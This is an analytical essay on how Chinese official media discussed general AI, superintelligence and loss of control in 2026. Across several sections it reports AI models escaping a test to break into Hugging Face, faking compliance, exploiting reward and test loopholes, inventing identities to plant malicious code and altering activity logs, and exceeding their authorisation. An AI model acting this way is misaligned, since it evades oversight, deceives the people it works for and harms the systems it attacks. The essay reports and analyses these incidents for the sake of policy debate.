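Fan Yaolin, of a research centre on public security in cyberspace under the industry ministry, thinks a general AI system should enter society only if people can observe what it does, trace who or what caused its actions, and constrain it, however able it is. In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) ("What kind of general AI do we need?"), printed in Guangming Daily on 5 November, Fan calls this "governable generality" (可治理的通用性) and would check for it first. Fan thinks arguments about speed overlook this, because people who celebrate each new benchmark score and people who call for a pause both treat generality as a matter of how much ability AI should have.

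Fan draws on the history of earlier technologies, which Zeng thinks is a poor guide. According to Fan, steam engines, electricity and the internet changed society because people eventually fitted them into systems of management and accountability. Fan expects general AI to need the same treatment, whereas Zeng doubts that people would get the chance. They may disagree less than they seem to, because Zeng is discussing AI beyond human ability and Fan is not.

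The essay uses the English abbreviation AGI after giving the Chinese term, but its examples are existing agents. Like Zhai Yun of the Party School, Fan warns that an agent's mistaken command can spread from one system to the next, and adds that it is then hard to tell which step caused the damage. Regulators therefore have to move from checking a model's output to checking an agent's actions.

Fan bases this on online advertising. A blue book (an industry report) by the China National Institute of Standardization and the advertising platform Ocean Engine proposed following an advertisement from the moment someone sees it, through the click, to the sale, instead of approving each picture or sentence separately. Separate checks can miss a fraud because each of its sentences may be acceptable. The comparison is useful for tracing an agent's actions, but an AI model, unlike a fraudulent advertiser,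 might get better at evading inspection because of the inspector's own training methods.

Fan takes that danger seriously and criticises the plan to build general AI first and add guardrails and red-team tests (simulated attacks) later. Fan argues that a model with information about its training or monitoring may pretend to comply. A model that learns to exploit loopholes in its reward, the score that training teaches it to maximise, may also learn to exploit the oversight itself. If the guardrails are outside the model, defenders must cover every route, while attackers need to find only one. Fan concludes that safety must be part of the system, like the load-bearing structure of a building.

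This is a good argument against relying on guardrails alone, but it does not show that built-in safety would work better. Developers would presumably have to build it in through training, and Fan's examples of pretence and loopholes are failures of training. Fan does not explain how to avoid them. Tracing an agent's actions is more practical, and would help investigators even if the agent's apparent values were a pretence.

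Fan worries that a general system could model each person's thinking and adjust its persuasion as it goes, until people are no longer in a position to judge what is true. He wants designers to treat people's freedom to think for themselves as inviolable. He also wants them to be accountable for long-term damage to the supply of information, since models that train repeatedly on unfiltered AI output can lose rare information and degrade. His idea of "governable" covers so many conditions that it is hard to see how any developer could prove before release that a system met them all.

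### The thousand-li horse and the thinking machine

Xi's fine horse is a 千里马, a legendary animal that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day. People's Daily used the same image on 6 August in a signed commentary by Meng Fanzhe, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026) ("Master the thousand-li horse of AI"). Meng begins with OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. He writes that some of the models completed the whole chain of intrusion and manipulation without instructions, and that this shows governance has fallen behind the technology.

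His conclusion, however, largely argues for Chinese open-source AI. Safety guardrails on several closed models prevented them from analysing the attack, so the platform's engineers finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model running on their own machines. Meng argues that open models strengthen defence and that the more people examine the code, the fewer risks go unnoticed. The episode shows that guardrails can hinder defenders. But a model that will analyse attack code for an investigator may do the same for an attacker, and reading a model's code reveals little about what it learned in training.

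Another People's Daily writer, Gu Yekai, used the horse metaphor again a month later in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) ("Understanding the thousand-li horse metaphor for AI"). Gu says that AI is moving from "passive training" to "autonomous evolution" (自主进化) but has no consciousness of its own. Like a horse, Gu argues, AI does not choose its direction, and whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it, how, and for what purpose. This is consistent with Zeng, who expected consciousness only in superintelligence, but it fits Meng's case badly because nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

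Neither Meng nor Gu mentions general AI or superintelligence. People's Daily Overseas Edition came closer to these subjects in July with a series of expert interviews on Xi's four questions. Zhu Konglin, who believed that machines could already think, asked in the first interview how people would keep their distinctive value when machines think as well as they do or better. Yet he expected AI to develop from a general tool into partners for particular industries, nearly the reverse of the path from narrow AI to general AI.

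Li Dehao, who runs a research institute on digital industry in Guangdong, was more worried. He compared AI to a fast-growing baby with immature parents and described three changes that make it harder to manage. Robots give AI hands and feet. Businesses are starting to give agents open-ended goals, such as continuing to make money, which an agent might pursue by unacceptable means. And AI improves exponentially while lawmakers work at a steady pace. Any of these could cause trouble well before machines surpass people. The next instalment, *当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？* ("When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be guaranteed?"), covered AI's role in decisions today, under a heading about leaving the final judgement to people.

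### General AI in PLA Daily

On 21 January 2025, a year before the Zeng interview, PLA Daily gave a full page to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). An English translation later appeared on LessWrong. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng are at the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. After spelling out 通用人工智能 once, the article uses the letters AGI, which removes much of the ambiguity in the Chinese term.

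Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons. They think it will react faster and know more than people, and that its largest effect will come from speeding up science and technology. Some scholars hope that better information will prevent wars caused by miscalculation, but Rong and Hu answer that it may also make commanders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first, and war becomes more likely.

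Rong and Hu also doubt that AGI would make a good deterrent. They argue that an enemy has less to fear from the machine's speed if people keep the authority to fire, but that giving the machine this authority would let it decide who lives and dies. They cite an experiment in which language models playing a war game launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral position. They credit the experiment to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where the paper was posted. The researchers were from Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions. Rong and Hu want AI to stay under human control, and also want the army to prepare for an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

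The translator found no follow-up to the article. PLA Daily's 2026 essays are about more immediate matters. In July Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua published an essay with the same title as Meng's later commentary. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology and write that its safety is ultimately a technical problem that technical progress must solve. Their examples are biased algorithms, poisoned data and deepfakes.

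On 24 November Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described how commanders will think in "intelligentised" war, the army's term for war that depends on AI. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026) ("Understanding the change in cognition in intelligentised war"), software sorts the data and estimates how likely each plan is to succeed, while people make strategic judgements and weigh values. The software might, for example, identify an enemy commander's habits from many intercepted messages. Drones and command posts can also observe and assess threats without waiting for orders, so a force can keep working after it loses its headquarters. Zhang and Meng do not discuss what would happen if the machines' assessments differed from what their commanders wanted.

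The next day's commentary by Zhang Xicheng, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) ("Strive to be first on the track of intelligentisation"), contrasts most clearly with Zeng. In 2023 Zeng told Shen that governing AI had gone from an optional exam question to a compulsory one. Zhang Xicheng calls preparing for intelligentised war a compulsory question too, and also a buzzer question (抢答题), which goes to whoever answers first. He warns that an army that falls half a beat behind will rarely get a chance to catch up. He is writing about drones, data links and training, so the army could follow his advice while China slowed its research on superintelligence. But officers who think this way would probably resist a slowdown if they came to see superintelligence as a weapon.

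### Asserted, supposed or attributed

An author may write about superhuman AI without predicting it. They may assert in their own voice that it exists or will come, suppose that it comes and ask what would follow, or attribute the expectation to someone else. All three can appear within a few lines, as in the paragraph where Rong and Hu ask whether people could control AGI. The table lists that paragraph's six sentences in order.

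| Sentence | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| "Perhaps one day AGI will surpass humans in capability." | Supposed; "perhaps" holds back from a forecast |
| Will people then be unable to supervise and control it? | A question that depends on the supposition |
| The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. | Attributed to Hinton, and about the past |
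| Some research teams believe that people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. | Attributed to unnamed teams, who say only "may" |
| Facing powerful AGI in the future, can people really control it? | A question that takes powerful AGI for granted |
| This deserves deep thought. | Asserted, but only about the question |

In this paragraph, the Chinese army newspaper's authors never say that superintelligence will escape control, although they drop "perhaps" by the fifth sentence. They are more definite elsewhere, calling large language models a representative form of AGI and stating that AGI will change the idea of war far more than mechanisation did. In an afterword, Ye Chaoyang is more cautious about progress, writing that each time people think they have covered 90 per cent of the distance, they may find they have barely passed 10.

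The Chinese verb 会 can mean either "will" or "would", so it can be unclear whether a writer is asserting something or supposing it. Zeng uses it when he says that superintelligence 会 develop a consciousness of its own. China Daily was right to use "would", because he is describing what superintelligence would be like. With "will", an English reader could mistake his definition for a prediction.

Zhong Yan's July commentary on Qiushi's website is the clearest example of attributing views about AI to others. Zhong Yan cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a complete loss of control, and Elon Musk's claims that AI may surpass human intelligence in every respect by 2030 and that general AI might escape human control and threaten human survival. Zhong Yan then gives a sceptic's view before writing that "more and more" opinion regards loss of control as a real risk. Zhong Yan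 evidently favours this view, but attributes it to unnamed others.

| Text | Human-level general AI | AI beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng, People's Daily | Asserted, in the loose sense that current models qualify | Supposed |
| Peng, People's Daily | Not forecast | Asserts that countries are trying to build it, not that they will succeed |
| Fan, Guangming Daily | Supposed | Not discussed |
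| Meng Fanzhe and Gu, People's Daily | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Zhu, People's Daily Overseas Edition | Supposed, though he asserts that machines already think | Supposed |
| Rong and Hu, PLA Daily | Asserted | Supposed; the difficulty of control is attributed |
| PLA Daily essays of July and November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Zhong Yan, Qiushi website | Attributed to Musk | Attributed to Musk |

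The only date for superhuman AI in these texts is Musk's forecast of 2030. Zeng wants governments to prepare early but does not say how long they have. Meng and Zhong Yan did not need forecasts of their own to discuss loss of control, because they could cite an OpenAI incident that had already happened.

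## Commentary that treats superintelligence warnings as hype or strategy

Other writers in the official press look for the interests behind American warnings about superintelligence. They claim that today's models are not on a path to general AI, that talk of superintelligence attracts capital, that warnings help companies that want their rivals regulated, and that Americans call for a slowdown to hold China back. The claims about regulation and China concern motives, and a company with selfish motives can still be right that superintelligence is possible.

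### Zhu Songchun's case against language models

Zhu Songchun makes the main technical argument. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and heads Peking University's school of intelligence science. On 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech, he spoke at the same conference in Shanghai. Guangming Online's *朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”* (2026) ("General intelligence must first answer what makes us human") lists three beliefs that, in his view, have long misdirected the industry's resources:

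- Large language models are general AI. Zhu thinks this confuses statistical matching with real understanding.
- Endless computing power and data will produce intelligence. Zhu calls this a superstition about "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers make them larger.
- AI threatens humanity. Zhu says people play up this threat and use "Oppenheimer-style marketing" (奥本海默式营销) to attract capital.

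Zhu does not reject general AI as a goal. He says it must choose its own goals beyond the tasks people set and plan how to reach them. It must also perceive the world through a body, apply what it learns to new situations, and act from an internal system of values that fits human ethics. He argues that current models fit patterns in text and have no motives of their own, so they can never answer the question "Why should I do this?"

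He claims that China has its own route. His team has developed an AI agent called Tongtong and a mathematical framework, CUV, meant to move research from tasks to values. He thinks the last barrier to general AI is social intelligence, which includes understanding roles, organisations and institutions, and that foreign systems are weak in this area. His team has therefore built a simulator of real city districts, using anonymised population data on the scale of a million people. Officials in Wuhan and elsewhere can use it to test policies or predict risks.

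Zhu dismisses chatbots, but the AI he wants to build is more unsettling because it would choose its own goals. That makes it closer to the superintelligence Zeng Yi described in People's Daily than to a tool. Zhu relies on the AI's values to make it safe, but he doesn't explain how anyone would check those values.

His argument also looks weaker since OpenAI agents powered by language models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. More than 700 agents took part, and they were highly coordinated and stealthy, according to Liu Haoran's article in Global Times on 11 September 2026. They went beyond their task, chose intermediate goals and planned how to reach them, which meets much of Zhu's first condition. Zhu could reply that the agents had no purpose of their own, but then the dispute is mostly about what counts as "general AI", and less about what language models can do.

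The evidence on scaling is mixed. Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote two days after Zhu's speech that Chinese companies had nearly matched American models with far less computing power. His commentary, *美国的科学叛徒们惊叫“狼来了”* (2026) ("America's traitors to science cry wolf"), celebrated Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. If Hu is right, computing power isn't all that matters. But K3 is also a very large language model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to a Global Times opinion article of 13 August 2026, so its success does little to support Zhu's alternative. Zhu's own evidence is that Tongtong beat GPT-5 on six tasks, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to approved partners by then.

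### Fear as a way of raising money

Robert Oppenheimer led the scientists who designed the first atomic bomb. Zhu's phrase presumably means that investors will pay more for a technology if they believe it could destroy the world. He says that in earlier booms, from face recognition and the metaverse to the rush of Chinese chatbots after ChatGPT, a good story raised expectations, and companies then spent heavily and struggled to make a profit.

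Seven weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that AI might kill everyone. The next day, Global Times' website summarised a story about this by the American news site Axios in *美研究员发出“末日警告”：AI若失控，可能会在将来毁灭人类* (2026) ("US researcher issues 'doomsday warning'"). Two Anthropic team leaders had publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

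Neither the report nor Liu's article, published two days later, accuses the researchers of pretending. The report gives one sentence to critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and obtain rules that favour them. It then weakens their case by adding that Axios's reporter had spent months talking to people inside the companies and found them increasingly alarmed. Liu's article opens with Coxon's statement that his warning was no marketing gimmick, then explains the problem of alignment and describes calls for legislation from both American parties.

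Later that month, the paper's English edition was much more sceptical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading laboratories to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published on 18 September, said their "ulterior motive" was to keep control of the market. It pointed out that their companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

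A day earlier, the columnist Li Yuhua had examined each company's interests in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026) ("Behind America's AI slowdown, another trap for China"), written for Guancha, which is not an official outlet. Li thinks OpenAI needs time to earn back what it has spent, and that Musk wants his company xAI to catch up. Unlike Zhu, who thinks frightening talk brings money in, Li thinks a slowdown would reduce the pressure to spend it.

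The people issuing the warnings can be sincere even though a frightening product may well attract investors. Coxon had just given up his job. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government for rules to slow development, according to a New York Times article excerpted in David Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reported that Anthropic also mentioned existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. Companies disclose risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so it would be an odd place for a sales pitch.

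Continued investment does not prove bad faith either. Liu repeats Axios's explanation that a company that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors. Executives who were sincerely afraid but did not trust their rivals to stop would also keep building.

### Rules that burden rivals

The August opinion article in Global Times, *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* ("Beware of American companies disrupting global AI cooperation for private gain"), gives the most detailed account of how safety rules could serve Anthropic. Its author directs a Fudan University research base on the international governance of cyberspace. He looks at three policies that Amodei supports and asks who would pay for them:

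- Limits on chip exports make it more expensive for Chinese companies to train models.
- Rules against "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers, make it harder for newcomers to learn from the leaders.
- Compulsory safety tests may cost more than small companies can afford.

All three would suit a business that sells access to closed models. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter opposing early, sweeping restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google later added their support, and Anthropic was the most notable company that did not. Amodei replied that he had never proposed a general ban on such models.

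Americans make the same accusation. Hu's July commentary quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, who suspected an OpenAI strategist of "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established companies. The strategist, Dean Ball, had written that the government could discourage the use of Chinese models by warning of possible back doors, and that it needed no evidence to do so. If Hu reports him fairly, this is good evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted protection from Chinese competition. But Ball was writing about back doors, so his remarks don't show that people who warn about superintelligence have the same purpose.

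The Fudan author also describes how regulation hurt Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the American government, citing national security, barred foreigners from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to shut the models off for all customers until late June. The author says Anthropic's security rhetoric had backfired. The episode makes the theory of a commercial strategy less convincing, since a company that invites governments to regulate AI can't be sure whom they will restrict.

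By late 2026 American companies had more reason to want rules against their rivals, because Chinese models were cheap and nearly as good as theirs. But with models becoming more capable, and after the Hugging Face attack, a regulator with no commercial interest might also reasonably want to test powerful models before release, especially open-weight ones, which their developers cannot recall. The Fudan author puts loss of control first in a list of "real problems" for China and the United States to discuss, so he seems to accept that the danger is real. He wants AI companies that help to shape security policy to disclose their commercial interests, and outside experts to check accusations of distillation. Both proposals would be useful even if Anthropic were right about superintelligence.

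Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had made a broader argument a year earlier in the China Daily article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025). Dong observes that scientists can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon but can't agree on the greatest danger from AI, so governments and companies can define that danger to suit themselves. In Dong's account, Americans who stress existential risk from the most advanced models present Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Unlike most of these writers, Dong also applies the argument to China, saying that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong adds that recognising these interests "doesn't mean denying reality".

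### "Threat narratives" and containment

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. The next day a Global Times commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Targeting Chinese AI: America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"), argued that his real aim was to preserve American dominance. It said he wanted to widen America's lead first, by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping distillation and guarding models against theft, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. The commentary did acknowledge that rapid progress has brought a danger of losing control of AI, and called this a problem for all humanity.

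Hu is more generous about Amodei's motives. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026) ("Amodei wants to turn an AI slowdown into a cage for China"), he accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risk. Hu says that nearly everyone he knows who uses the AI agent OpenClaw keeps it on a separate computer, in case it steals their bank passwords. But he believes Amodei also wants the American government to hold back Chinese competitors.

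Amodei was open about much of this. Guancha's report of 14 September says he wanted any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, and any agreement with China to include strict verification. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Chinese commentators had other reasons for suspicion. Hu's commentary of 9 September cites a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that proposed considering military strikes on Chinese data centres if China looked likely to reach AGI first. Hu acknowledges that the report was not government policy.

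A slowdown is still a strange way to contain China. The United States would keep more of its lead by restricting chips without slowing its own laboratories. Trump opposed a slowdown on 13 September because he wanted America to stay ahead. Hu puts the gap between the two countries' models at three to six months. If he is right, a six-month American pause would erase the lead unless China slowed down too.

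Li has the best answer to this objection, because his argument holds even if Amodei is telling the truth about the danger. He expects a joint slowdown to depend on tests of models, monitoring of computing power and outside inspections. If American companies already have standards for these, their standards could become the international rules and limit how quickly China catches up. Li calls the invitation to slow down a "Hongmen banquet" (鸿门宴), after a feast in 206 BC whose host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. China could either accept unfavourable rules or be blamed for refusing to make AI safe.

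In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), Qi Xijia of Global Times reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop are both trying to contain China. If both policies count as containment, almost nothing Washington did could disprove this version of the containment theory. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is only a sales story, because a strategist who would consider bombing data centres to stop a rival from building AGI evidently takes it seriously.

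The government's remarks were more restrained. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi objected to "overstretching" national security in his July speech. He did not attribute warnings about AI to a plot against China. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made the remark that foreign journalists later quoted as "fearmongering". He was answering a reporter's question about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security.

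Xinhua's Chinese report quotes Guo as saying that 散播各种威胁叙事 ("spreading threat narratives of all kinds"), confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He could have meant narratives about a threat from China, from AI or both. The Chinese headline suggests he meant AI, since it uses 人工智能威胁叙事 ("AI threat narratives"), but that phrase does not appear in his quoted answer. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) uses the stronger term "fear-mongering" and omits the part of the question about China, so English readers would assume that Guo was dismissing fears of AI itself.

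Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, later wrote that Beijing had dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering". But she found that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in the same month, describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance about whether it could exceed human control. Qing Yuan's November essay similarly criticizes export controls and warns about human survival.

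### Alarm and dismissal in the same outlets

Several outlets published both alarming and dismissive texts in 2026, sometimes within days.

| Outlet | Alarm | Dismissal or suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Global Times | 9 and 11 September: researchers' extinction warnings | 13, 16 and 18 September: containment and market dominance |
| Guangming Online | 10 September: its account reposts the "doomsday" report | 20 July: Zhu's speech |
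| Xinhua | 11 March: "technological runaway" in military AI | 14 September: "fear-mongering" |
| Science and Technology Daily | 1 October: frequent loss-of-control incidents | 8 July: American safety limits as "America First" |

Much of the contrast in Global Times is probably due to different desks producing the pieces. Its news reports summarised American coverage of the researchers, while its commentary responded to Amodei's proposals about China. Xinhua was quoting two ministries on different subjects. Its *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin's answer to a question about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of AI. Jiang also said that the dystopia in the film *The Terminator* "could one day come true", according to TRT World.

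The intended audience explains less of the difference in coverage. Global Times wrote about market dominance in English, but published both the extinction warnings and the "Cold War script" commentary in Chinese. This variety suggests that editors had no settled line on whether superintelligence was possible or close. They more consistently criticised the United States, whether for its army's use of AI, its companies' recklessness or its policy towards China. In Science and Technology Daily, Hu Dingkun accused Washington of using safety as a pretext to keep the best models for itself, but ended by asking the United States and China to manage AI's risks together.

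This approach will be harder to maintain if Chinese systems cause similar incidents. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". But Thorbecke cites the American company Frontier Security as saying that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had already exploited a loophole in its test environment.

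## Qiushi's November 2026 warning of an intelligence explosion

Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi is about international cooperation, mostly slow negotiations, poor countries' lack of computing power and governments that restrict exports. The claim that AI might threaten human survival takes up one sentence of about 70 characters in an essay of more than 3,000. Foreign readers who know only that much-quoted sentence would probably misjudge what the essay is about.

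### The argument in three parts

In the first part, Qing Yuan lists four challenges. The first is that the technology is hard to regulate, because AI keeps improving by "autonomous iteration" and older methods of evaluation can't predict what advanced agents will be able to do. The second is that harm spreads across borders, and the warning about survival appears under this challenge.

The third challenge is inequality. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The first figure is surprising because Chinese companies have released so many models, and the essay doesn't explain how the bank counted them. The fourth challenge is disagreement about values. In Qing Yuan's account, America and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries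 balance those rights against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. Governments therefore set different ethical limits on weapons, deepfakes and data.

In the second part, Qing Yuan credits the United Nations, the G20 and several regional groups with making a start, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. But Qing Yuan complains that technical standards take years to negotiate, the forums barely coordinate, and countries that agree on principles can't agree on rules. For example, governments have different requirements for reporting software flaws. Qing Yuan says that in 2026 a single flaw in an open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, partly because the authorities didn't share information in time. Finally, Qing Yuan criticizes "certain countries" for imposing export controls and forming exclusive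 clubs outside the UN. Nearly all readers would assume this means the United States, though Qing Yuan doesn't name it here.

The third part proposes remedies, after listing Xi's four proposals from Shanghai as the "fundamental guidance" for dealing with the problem.

### After deepfakes, sabotage and war

The dangers in the paragraph on cross-border harm become more serious, ending with the survival warning, which follows the phrase 更令人警惕的是 ("still more alarming"). The wording also becomes less certain from one danger to the next.

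| Danger, in the essay's order | Words that mark certainty | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and manipulation of opinion | 已构成现实威胁 ("already a real threat") | Happening now |
| AI attacks on water and power systems | 接连遭遇 ("suffered one after another") | Happened in 2026 |
| An algorithm's mistake escalates a conflict | 极易 ("very easily") | Likely if armies rely on such systems |
| Frontier models break free of human constraints | 已有…迹象 ("there are already signs") | Signs only |
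| An intelligence explosion | None | Left open |
| AI develops goals that people did not expect | 有可能 ("it is possible that") | Possible |
| Major risks to human survival | 甚至可能 ("may even") | Possible, as the extreme case |

Qing Yuan supports the first two with events from 2026. People forged audio of politicians and altered historical footage, and criminals used AI to break into the utilities of several cities. The essay doesn't name the politicians or cities, so readers can't check the cases. On war, Qing Yuan argues that AI leaves commanders less time to decide, and that international law doesn't settle who is guilty when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime.

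Right after the survival warning, Qing Yuan says that all these dangers cross borders, spread fast and are too much for any one country to handle. The warning is therefore the last and largest example in a case for cooperation. The case doesn't depend on it, since forged audio and attacks on power grids already cross borders, so Qing Yuan could include a remote danger without weakening the argument much or having to show that the danger was likely.

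*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that on 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal AI risks, including a threat to the security of China's political system. Chen did not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). His greatest concern was deepfakes and influence campaigns that could upset social stability, followed by cyber threats. Qing Yuan's essay begins with nearly the same two dangers but goes on to discuss war and human survival. Chen's list carries more weight, because a minister's signed essay has more authority than one by an author without a title.

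### "Already signs"

In the first clause of the sentence, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models, the most advanced ones, already show signs of 脱离人类约束 ("breaking away from human constraints"). 约束 covers rules and restrictions, and is weaker than 控制 ("control"). A model that goes online after its testers have forbidden it has broken a constraint, even if they can still switch it off.

The essay gives no example, but Chinese readers had seen several by November. Two and a half weeks before the essay appeared, Hu Naying reviewed recent incidents in which models had overstepped their tasks, writing in the newspaper Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Hu helps run safety governance at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. In one case, a model judged that its target might be a real system, then treated this as part of the test and continued.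 In another, a model invented identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and altered its activity records when people became suspicious. In its own tests, the academy found that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

This is good support for "signs", but Hu Naying is more cautious than Qing Yuan. Hu Naying writes that the incidents are not enough to prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it has a consciousness of its own. Some testers had turned off the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and downloading published test material does far less damage than breaking into a company's servers. Hu Naying adds that behaviour resembling deception can do real harm whether or not the model has human-like intentions.

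### Goals that people did not expect

The second clause, about the future, introduces the intelligence explosion (智能爆发, which can also mean a looser "burst"). Qing Yuan cites no source for the idea, but it was in the news. Seven weeks earlier, Olson (2026) had reported for Axios, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, that AI pioneers and executives were warning of an "intelligence explosion". Weng Chunlu had also written about one in 2025, so Qing Yuan could have found the idea in Chinese.

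Qing Yuan writes that during this explosion AI may develop goals 与人类预期不一致 ("inconsistent with human expectations"). Writers on AI risk usually worry about goals that conflict with what people want, and an unexpected goal need not do that. A system built to design batteries might also start looking for ways to make cheaper paint, which would harm no one. Only the next clause shows that Qing Yuan means harmful goals.

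In the incidents that Chinese writers discussed in 2026, models broke rules to pursue goals that people had given them. Zhong Yan's July commentary on Qiushi's website explained this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine turns the whole Earth into paper clips without any change in its goal or any intent to harm. Qing Yuan describes a different danger, an AI that acquires new goals as it becomes more capable. That could happen, but a model that cheats to get a high score is much stronger evidence for Zhong Yan's danger than for Qing Yuan's.

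### The threat to survival

The last clause is more hedged than most English summaries of it. Qing Yuan writes that major security risks which threaten human survival "may even appear". This is weaker than saying that AI may threaten human survival, because a risk might not happen, and here the risk itself is only possible. The adverb 甚至 ("even") marks such risks as the far end of a range.

Qing Yuan also doesn't state what would cause the risks. The clause follows one about goals, so the natural reading is that AI with the wrong goals would produce the danger, but grammatically the risks simply "appear" (出现). Qing Yuan doesn't explain how an AI with unexpected goals would come to endanger everyone, whether by seizing weapons, by outcompeting people for resources or in some other way, and doesn't use the word for extinction (灭绝). Chinese writers also apply the phrase 威胁人类生存 ("threaten human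 survival") to climate change and nuclear war, and it doesn't have to mean the death of every person.

The sentence gives no probability or date, so in those respects it is less definite than Zhong Yan's commentary, which repeated Hinton's and Musk's forecasts. But Zhong Yan attributed the warning about survival to Musk, and quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Qing Yuan names no source for the warning and includes no sceptic's reply.

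### What comes from Xi's speech

Much of the essay's language comes from Xi's speech in Shanghai, but none of Xi's words are in the paragraph that contains the warning.

| Treatment | Language | Where in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | AI innovation is in an "unprecedented" active period; countries should build a just and equitable system of governance | Opening; start of part three |
| Repeated without quotation marks | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI "always under human control"; opposition to stretching the concept of national security; no "new historical injustice" | Part three |
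| Paraphrased | Xi's question about thinking machines; his fine horse | Part one; ending |
| Added | Self-evolving agents, signs of escape, an intelligence explosion and a threat to survival; military AI | Part one |
| Added | Room for industry to experiment; starting with the least sensitive subjects | Part three |
| Left out | AI as a "trusted tool"; measures to prevent loss of control | |

Qing Yuan's paraphrases change Xi's meaning slightly. Xi's question about thinking machines becomes a reason why different cultures and political systems disagree once machines begin to think and algorithms take part in decisions. Qing Yuan also replaces Xi's wish for the horse to run both fast and steadily with a wish for people to master it (驾驭好), the verb that People's Daily had used in August.

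The omissions are stranger. Qing Yuan warns about models that escape human constraints but doesn't quote Xi's one line on loss of control, even though it was the obvious line to use and would have given the warning some of Xi's authority. Most likely, Qing Yuan was working through Xi's four proposals and overlooked it. Nearly all of the borrowed language comes from those proposals and Xi's introduction, and the line on loss of control comes later, in his closing remarks.

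### Remedies for a smaller problem

Qing Yuan proposes four remedies but does not consider slowing AI down or stopping any kind of research. The first is to use technology to speed up governance, so that governance keeps up with AI. Qing Yuan says countries should develop tools that find risks, trace software flaws and detect deepfakes, and should share them as open source.

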